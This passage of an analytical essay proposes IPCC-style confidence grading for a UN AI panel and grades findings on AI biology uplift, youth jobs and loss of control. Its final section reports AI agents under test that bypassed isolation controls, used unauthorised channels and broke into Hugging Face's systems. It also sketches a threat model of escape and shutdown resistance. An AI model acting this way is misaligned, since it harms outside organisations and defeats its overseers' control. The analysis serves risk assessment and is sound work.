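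The panel has to describe the conditions precisely enough for readers to recognise them. "If safeguards improve" could mean a new law or a software update. Each estimate also needs its own confidence level, because researchers may know a lot about how present safeguards perform and almost nothing about a testing regime that no country has tried.

### Very small probabilities of very large harm

Egg Syntax recognised that AI researchers sometimes need to discuss more extreme probabilities than the IPCC's terms can distinguish, and thought that numerical ranges might become more important there. A panel could divide the bottom of the scale into numerical bands without inventing a word for each. The last column again assumes a disaster that would kill ten million people:

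| Probability | As odds | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10,000–100,000 |
| 0.01–0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
| 0.001–0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 100–1,000 |
| Below 0.001% | Less than 1 in 100,000 | Fewer than 100 |

The panel should print each probability as both a percentage and odds, because the public gave very different answers when the Forecasting Research Institute changed from one format to the other. It also has to state the period each probability covers.

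Few analyses of AI risk are reliable enough for the lowest probability bands. Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-million chance of disaster but admit a 1% chance that their reasoning contains a serious mistake. If the reasoning is wrong, they would put the chance of disaster at 1 in 100. The possible mistake adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times the figure they calculated. Before a panel uses one of these bands, it should estimate how likely its argument is to be wrong. If it cannot, it should say only that the chance of disaster is below 1%.

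### Strength of knowledge

Risk science, the general study of how to assess and manage risks, has a label that would suit these cases. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe how analysts give a range of probabilities and then rate the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. An analyst who puts the chance that a model gives inaccurate information at 25 to 50% considers this at least as probable as two heads in a row with a fair coin, and no more probable than heads on a single toss. Her rating of the knowledge depends on such things as the data, methods, theory and main assumptions.

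This rating resembles an IPCC confidence level, but the IPCC's co-chairs wanted authors to assign probabilities only when confidence was high or very high. In the approach that Wilson and colleagues describe, analysts can give a probability with any rating, including "weak". An AI panel could therefore write "between 1 and 20%, based on weak knowledge" when a government has to decide before better evidence exists. The range should usually be wide if the knowledge is weak, for the reasons Hill and his co-authors give.

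Wilson and colleagues point out that a careful assessment of scarce data would be rated "weak", although it might be better work than a careless assessment of plentiful data. Authors may find the label easier to accept because it means that little is known, not that they did a poor job.

Studies often leave out the information a panel would need to give a range. Wilson and colleagues reviewed research on whether AI hiring tools are fair. Only one of 21 common measures could express uncertainty as a probability, and 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much they varied. This variation can change the conclusion. Under one rule, a tool is unfair if it selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most selected group. In an example they give, two tools have the same average ratio of 85%, but the one with more variable results is over 60% more likely to fall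 below 80%. A panel that saw only the averages would treat the tools as equally risky.

The 80% limit is also uncertain, but for a different reason. It comes from legal tradition, and Wilson and colleagues know of no evidence that it marks unfairness better than 70% or 90% would. More data on the tools cannot settle where the limit should be. Assessors should state such assumptions in a strength-of-knowledge rating so that readers do not expect the next study to remove them.

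*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) also separates a forecast from confidence in the process and reasoning behind it, although it treats this confidence as a probability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the paper's example, the main claim is that an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. This rests on two smaller claims: that the system would not help people carry out conventional attacks, and that it creates no risk of new kinds of attack. As with the hot, dry summer, both claims together can be less probable than either alone. A panel should therefore grade each claim and give their combination a grade no higher than that of the weaker claim.

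Wilson and colleagues report some consensus among specialists that a probability is more useful with a strength-of-knowledge rating than with other kinds of uncertainty judgment. They propose an "AI Risk Report Card" for presenting results, but say that researchers still have to test whether it helps. Until that happens, an AI panel has no good reason to introduce a third vocabulary. It could use the IPCC's confidence levels and borrow the practice of attaching wide probability ranges to low confidence ratings.

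### Language models as graders

Dating and updating hundreds of grades would take a lot of work, and language models might do some of it. *CLIMATEX* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2023) tested a related skill on climate reports. It collected 8,094 sentences with confidence levels from the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, removed the levels from 300 of them, and asked models to guess which of four levels each had carried. OpenAI's GPT-4 was right 47.0% of the time after seeing four examples. Three people without climate expertise averaged 36.3%, and random guessing would give 25%. All the models tended to rate low- and medium-confidence findings too highly.

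The models distinguished the levels about twice as well in the volume published before GPT-3.5's training data ended as in the two published afterwards. Lacombe and colleagues took this as a strong sign that the models had partly memorized the reports, though the volumes also cover different subjects.

They repeated the test with newer models two years later. In Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, the results were:

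| Grader | Correct confidence level |
|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| A small model trained on the other IPCC sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| OpenAI's o3, using a program it wrote | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |

The model may have reached 89.3% by weighing the evidence well or by looking up the answers, and the experiment cannot show which. The IPCC's reports are on the web, with the confidence level printed at the end of each sentence, and Lacombe and colleagues describe no step that kept the search from finding the original sentence.

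The program o3 wrote also shows a weakness in the test, because it did better than the non-experts without using any evidence. It chose a confidence level from words in the sentence, such as "high" for "very likely" and "medium" for "suggest". A model that relied on such cues to grade a draft report would give high grades to boldly worded claims.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.7% of the time without reasoning and 45.0% with a little. Its accuracy fell to 35.7% with somewhat more reasoning and returned to 41.7% with the maximum. As it reasoned for longer, it also became more likely, at first, to give too high a level.

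*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether models can choose suitable words when they already have the numbers. The researchers gave nine models simulated forecasts of events such as floods and cancer. For each forecast, a model chose one of the IPCC's seven likelihood terms and one of seven terms for uncertainty, from "completely certain" to "completely uncertain". The researchers scored how well the order of the words matched the order of the numbers. The best possible score was 1, and models lost points for words they never used.

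OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty, and no other model scored above 0.40 for uncertainty. When the researchers measured uncertainty by the spread of the forecasts, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. Giving the models the summary figures directly did not help. Their answers were mostly moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain".

Those choices may have been more sensible than the scores suggest, because none of the simulated forecasts was very uncertain. For an event with about a 50% chance, even the widest set of forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "completely uncertain" would have been a strange description of it. The study also represented uncertainty only as the spread of the forecasts, whereas a confidence level depends on the quality and independence of the evidence.

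GPT-5.4 gave the same answer every time it saw the same forecast. A panel could use a model this consistent to check its drafts for errors, such as a printed range that does not match its likelihood term or a claim that two chapters grade differently. A model could also list the findings that a new paper might affect, so that experts know which grades to review.

None of these studies justifies letting a model assign the grades. Newer models may do better, and a panel could find out by giving them the evidence for findings that experts have graded but not yet published. It should also ask a second group of experts to grade those findings, because Lacombe and colleagues had no expert comparison and suspect that even specialists might do poorly. Using one model for the whole report would add a risk, because any bias it had would affect every grade. And if the model came from a company whose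 products the panel was assessing, the company would in effect be helping to grade the evidence about them.

### Objections to adoption

Critics can argue that defined terms would make guesses about AI seem better supported than they are. Climate scientists have physical laws and more than a century of measurements to work from, while experts on AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If a panel uses the IPCC's vocabulary to call a catastrophe "very unlikely (0–10%)", ministers may assume that the panel has the same kind of evidence as the IPCC.

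This objection has a partial answer. Defining a word the panel already uses does not make its findings more precise, and authors can still describe the evidence without giving a probability. But a scheme cannot force them to leave the probability out. A panel should therefore reserve likelihood terms for findings backed by relevant data, and present the rest as estimates by named groups of experts.

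Grading would also take time, and results in this field are out of date within months. Members of the UN panel might prefer to spend that time reading new research, and readers might learn more from that than from grades on old findings.

Grading takes a manageable amount of time if the panel grades only its main findings. Half an hour of discussion on each of 40 findings adds up to 20 hours, or two and a half working days, plus the time to write the traceable accounts. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) attributes delay at the IPCC to line-by-line approval by governments, which an AI panel could do without. Grades can save time later, because the panel could update one finding and its grade without waiting for the next full report.

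Governments may bargain over the labels, as they sometimes do in IPCC meetings, and they could be more tempted to do so with AI. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15%. Either might want a weaker grade for a finding that could lead to limits on its companies. Changing "high confidence" to "medium confidence" replaces only one word and looks like scientific caution, so a government may find it easier to get than the removal of the whole finding.

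Morse and colleagues' voting rule would stop one country from blocking a text. Any state on their 40-member council could add a footnote, but changing the wording would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes. That protects the report from a single government but not from a large group. It would be safer to let governments add footnotes but have only the experts set the grades. The report would lose some political support, since governments are more likely to defend a text they helped to write.

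Experts would still bargain among themselves if they used confidence grades, as they already do without them. Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN panel, told reporters that it had required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National. Under that rule, members who doubt a finding can keep it out. If the panel used confidence levels, it could include the finding with a low grade and show who disagreed. The procedures for the International AI Safety Report, described in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, already say that the report should acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

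The hardest objection to answer is that low grades would become an excuse for doing nothing. The gravest AI risks concern events that have not happened, so they may keep a low grade until it is too late to prevent them. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* quotes a passage in which the UN panel also describes this "evidence dilemma". A company opposing a new law could truthfully tell a parliament that scientists had only low confidence in the danger.

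Leaving out confidence grades would not stop a company from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, because it could quote "remains uncertain" just as easily as "low confidence". A panel can make such quotations less effective by explaining in the same sentence why confidence is low, how severe the harm could be, and when better evidence might arrive. Delay is sometimes the right choice, and these details would help a government judge whether it would learn anything by waiting a year.

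The panel should also grade its reassuring findings on the same scale. If poor tests give it low confidence that a model is dangerous, they will usually give it low confidence that the model is safe. Printing both grades would show a parliament that the weak evidence does not favour the company. Whether the parliament acts would still depend on how much risk its members are willing to accept.

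## Three disputed AI findings, graded

The examples below grade claims about biology, jobs and loss of control over AI. The grades use the IPCC's confidence levels and likelihood terms, but they are illustrations and do not come from any assessment body. Most of the claims appear in a narrow and a broad version, to show how much confidence an assessor loses by being more precise.

### AI and novices in the laboratory

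The first claim is that access to AI chatbots makes people without laboratory training more likely to succeed at the kind of work needed to produce a virus. AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, but these tests cannot show whether a beginner will keep cells alive.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory, without instructions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which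 group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

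On the main measure, the AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase in success. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher rate.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds. "No significant difference" correctly describes the result, but it doesn't mean that AI made no difference.

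The researchers then pooled all five tasks in the trial, including two simpler ones, in a statistical model. It estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the same upper limit as before, by coincidence), and gave an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, but these results are far from independent, because the same people took all the steps and someone who gives up early misses the later ones too.

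The dispute is mostly about how to interpret one result. Officials can quote 5.2% against 6.6% as reassurance, or 21 steps out of 22 as a reason to worry. Possible bias from the funders is a smaller concern. One of the trial's two funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, but the funders commented on the design without having authority over it, and Hong and colleagues had registered their main measure in advance.

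An assessor might rate the evidence as limited, since it comes mainly from one good but imprecise trial. Agreement might be medium. Specialists and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, so they expected help from AI but overestimated how many people would finish. The two versions of the finding could then read:

- Narrow: "Access to the AI models of mid-2025 made novices about 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical task of this kind (low confidence)."
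- Broad: "Access to the AI models of mid-2025 likely (66–100%) multiplied novices' success at a typical task of this kind by between 0.7 and 2.6 (medium confidence)."

A likelihood term is defensible in the broad version because the range comes from an experiment. "Likely" allows for errors that the 95% interval does not cover, whereas "extremely likely" would take the interval literally. The interval covers only chance variation under one statistical model, which Hong and colleagues chose after the trial, and the whole trial took place at one site. IPCC authors similarly called a range of past warming "likely" although it rested on 90% intervals.

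The broad version allows that AI made no difference, or even hindered novices slightly. It is still useful to an official who feared that these models had made novices ten times as successful.

#### Why the trial says little about later models

Both versions specify mid-2025 models, and a panel should keep that wording. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only on day 28 of the 39, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Participants had particular trouble with the DNA task because the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised biology models make far fewer such errors.

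Fixing one weak point can have a large effect when people have to complete every task. Suppose novices succeed at the three core tasks 70%, 20% and 40% of the time, independently. Then 5.6% finish all three (0.7 × 0.2 × 0.4). If a better model raises only the second rate to 60%, the share who finish all three triples to 16.8%.

Users may improve as well. In the trial, people who used AI more did no better at the cell task, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between weeks two and eight, the AI group came to think less of the help it was getting, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped. Beginners with more practice at questioning a model might get more out of it. But if the hard part is learning what a healthy cell culture looks like, a demonstration may remain more useful than text.

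For later models, an assessor should give no confidence level and write "limited evidence, low agreement". Computer-based studies cannot supply the missing evidence because they don't test whether people can use information at a laboratory bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, gave novices written, multiple-choice and coding tasks, which can show only whether people find the right information.

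#### Other reasonable grades

GRADE reviewers would start at high certainty because AI access was assigned at random. They might then lower the narrow version by two levels for imprecision, to low, and the broad version by one, to moderate. They could lower both again if the question were about real attackers, who would have to obtain the materials and connect the steps. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and tested the steps separately.

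A stricter IPCC author might remove "likely" from the broad version, since the working group co-chairs wanted probabilities only with high confidence. A security official might think both versions address the wrong question, because she cares about how many novices succeed, with or without AI. Only 9 of the 153 finished the core tasks. At the top of the first interval, AI would raise the internet group's success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, which she might find alarming even though most novices would still fail.

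### AI and young people's jobs

The claim "AI is taking young people's jobs" is too vague to grade. A gradable version is that, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI has reduced employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks.

The main evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which analyses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. The paper sorts occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall had been 15%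 in July 2025. It came mainly from slower hiring, not from more people leaving or losing their jobs, and experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

#### Results that seem to conflict

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They linked surveys on chatbot use to official records. Most employers in exposed occupations had taken up chatbots, and workers reported benefits, but Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% two years after the launch of ChatGPT. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, reported that this also held for early-career jobs.

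The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the early evidence on employment "mixed", citing some studies that found no change in overall employment and others that found a decline among junior workers. These results can all be true. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses, and young workers make up less than a tenth of their sample. Even if the share were a full tenth, and 57% of those workers were in the two most exposed fifths, a 19% shortfall among that 57% would lower total employment by only about 1% (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.19).

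The Danish result for early-career jobs is harder to reconcile with the American one. Denmark may differ from the United States. The Danish estimates stop two years after the launch, while the American gap was still widening in 2026. Comparing workers' pay can also miss people who were never hired, although Humlum and Vestergaard looked at whole workplaces too.

A second conflict concerns the size of the American gap. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the ADP data. In a national survey, the difference was 2.2 points, and the interval included zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the discrepancy mostly to education, health care and public administration, and partly to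 revised survey weights. The firms in the ADP sample are also larger than average.

#### Remote work as the explanation

The main dispute is about the cause. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work may explain much of what others attribute to AI. New employees are harder to supervise and train remotely, so a firm that works remotely may prefer someone experienced. They studied 243 million new hires in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia, and found that AI and remote work affect largely the same occupations (the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77).

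When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure alone, higher exposure was associated with a fall of 1.34 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. When they also accounted for remote work, the estimated fall shrank to 0.41 points. The estimate for remote work changed much less when they accounted for AI, from 1.69 to 1.42 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran a similar check with the same measure of remote work and got a different answer. Their estimates compare 22-to-25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths:

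| Factors allowed for | Employment gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 percentage points |
| Interest rates | 18 |
| Remote work | 15 |
| Education | 9 |
| All three | 8 (statistically indistinguishable from zero) |

Allowing for remote work therefore cut one team's estimate for AI by about 70% and the other's by about 15%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a link with AI, so they suspect that the results differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online CVs, not payrolls.

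A few occupations can help separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. Bank tellers and receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but cannot work from home, while family therapists can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Among jobs that cannot be done remotely, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower employment growth for young workers where exposure to AI was higher, which counts against remote work as the whole explanation.

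The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* in the newsletter Forked Lightning. That timing is evidence against AI as the cause. The article also argues that remote work prepared office tasks for automation. If so, remote work and AI acted together, and nobody could say how much of the decline each caused.

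Education also complicates the estimate. Exposed occupations employ more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people who recently entered the job market. If that disruption made graduates harder to employ, the 9-point estimate is better. But if AI is good at what colleges teach, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect, and the 18-point estimate is closer.

#### Recent graduates

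Studies of people entering the job market give more reason for doubt. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work but found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment rose over three years among young people both with and without degrees, although graduates are considerably more likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weak job market.

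That is a good argument against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment in general, but it is weaker for particular occupations. A slow economy could hurt both groups while AI does further harm in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that need no degree.

In NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026), Humlum points to a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. The firms that invested most in AI had 12% more entry-level employees two years after adopting it. This might mean that AI creates junior jobs, or that firms that were already growing had more money to spend on AI.

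#### The grades

Studies report conflicting results about the size of the gap and explain the same pattern differently, so it helps to grade the gap and its cause separately. An assessor might rate the evidence as medium for both, but agreement as medium for the gap and low for the cause. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) quotes the European Central Bank's view that there is not yet enough evidence to attribute Europe's rising youth unemployment specifically to AI or to remote work.

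- Narrow: "AI has reduced employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations by 9 to 18 percentage points, relative to the least exposed (low confidence)."
- Broad: "Since late 2022, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has grown more slowly in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed (medium confidence). Researchers disagree about how much of the difference AI caused."

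The broad version deserves more confidence because it specifies neither the size nor the cause. Its second sentence is necessary because many readers would otherwise assume a cause.

Neither version should have a likelihood term. The statistical margins in these studies measure how much the gap might vary by chance, not the probability that AI caused it. A panel could ask economists privately for that probability, but should present their answers as opinions.

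Another assessor might have medium confidence that AI caused at least a small part of the gap. She could point out that the decline is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than assist with them, and that it shrinks steadily with age. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that combination. The gap also kept widening after interest rates peaked. A more sceptical assessor could give the narrow version very low confidence, because the national survey shows a much smaller gap and because exposed and unexposed jobs were already on different paths before ChatGPT. The two would disagree mostly about how far to trust one company's payroll data over a smaller but more representative survey.

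### Loss of control

AI agents have acted outside their authorised limits on real systems. Public arguments about losing control of AI often conflate this with the forecast that AI systems will one day escape human control and cause a catastrophe.

#### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened in July 2026 while the company was testing several models' hacking skills. The models bypassed controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

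A panel could state this as fact. OpenAI had no reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its own. Hugging Face, the victim, published a separate technical report (Fortune, 2026). From early in its response, OpenAI worked with outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done (OpenAI, 2026). Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then published a 91-page analysis.

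That analysis was not fully independent. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI requested it and asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The restriction limits what they could learn about how often the models had behaved this way before. It gives no reason to doubt the break-in itself, so the finding needs no label:

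"In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing bypassed the controls isolating them from the internet and broke into another company's systems."

Calling this "virtually certain" would only make readers wonder what the remaining doubt was.

#### What the agents were doing

People agree about the break-in but interpret it differently. OpenAI said the models had no malicious intent and were trying to solve the problem it had set them. A Hugging Face employee who helped write that company's report also thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On this account, the models were looking for test answers and the test environment was badly sealed.

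But a system that breaks into another company to finish its task is dangerous whether or not it intends harm. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models did not pursue the aims people intended. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the technical report says the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and that the agents had also got into other outside environments. These reports make it hard to dismiss the break-in as a single accident.

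It would be just as wrong to use the incident to estimate how often AI agents break rules in ordinary work, because these models were running with reduced safeguards in hacking tests. GRADE reviewers would call the incident indirect evidence about AI assistants doing everyday tasks such as booking flights.

An assessor might have medium confidence that the agents broke in to do better at their test rather than to escape human oversight. The developer and the victim agree on this motive, but they had to infer it from what the agents did and wrote. An assessor who gives less weight to a developer's reassuring account of its own models could choose low confidence.

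#### The forecast of catastrophe

The claim that AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 cannot be assessed from how often such events have occurred, because none has. The evidence consists of theory, expert opinion and incidents that resemble, at most, an early step toward such a catastrophe.

Suppose that an agent that has broken out of a test could do harm on a global scale only if it then kept running when people tried to shut it down, gained the means to do that harm, and overcame whatever people then did to stop it. Suppose also that an assessor can defend only a range of 10 to 50% for each of these three steps, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all three is then between 0.1% (0.1³) and 12.5% (0.5³).

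The July incident changes this calculation. If the first step, breaking out, had also been uncertain at 10 to 50%, the range would have been 0.01 to 6.25%. Establishing the step as fact raises both ends, but the upper end is still 125 times the lower one. The invented figures may also be wrong in ways the range does not show. A catastrophe could happen by a route that skips one of the steps, or the incident could lead developers to build safeguards that make all the later steps less probable.

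Experts' own estimates of the probability of any kind of existential catastrophe from AI vary as widely, from about 0.1% in one group to 20% in another. Because evidence is limited and agreement is low, the IPCC's grid allows neither a confidence level nor a likelihood term.

- Narrow: "An existential catastrophe caused by AI systems beyond human control is very unlikely (0–10%) by 2100." The evidence does not support this sentence, because it would rule out estimates that informed people defend.
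- Broad: "We cannot estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI systems beyond human control (limited evidence, low agreement). Experts' estimates for AI catastrophes of all kinds by 2100 range from about 0.1% to 20%, depending on the group."

Between the break-in and the catastrophe, there are forecasts that a panel could grade and later score. One is that agents from some developer will again break into an outside organisation's systems without permission before the end of 2027. The agents in July reached more than one outside environment, and models are becoming more capable, but developers now have a strong reason to improve their controls. "Likely" with medium confidence seems reasonable:

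| Statement | Illustrative label |
|---|---|
| AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026 | None, stated as fact |
| They did so to do better at their test, not to escape oversight | Medium confidence |
| Agents will break into an outside organisation's systems again before the end of 2027 | Likely (66–100%), medium confidence |
| AI systems beyond human control will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Limited evidence, low agreement |

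An assessor who thinks governments need some number for the last row could publish a lower bound, such as "at least 0.1%", if she can defend it. A sceptic would reply that nobody can defend even 0.1%, because every step in the argument after the first is conjecture. Both could still endorse the first row, and probably the third.

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to operate outside anyone's control. The July break-in does not refute that, since breaking into a company is far easier than staying outside everyone's control. But a panel that had published the same claim with a date and a review date would have had to reassess it that summer, and either defend it or lower its confidence.
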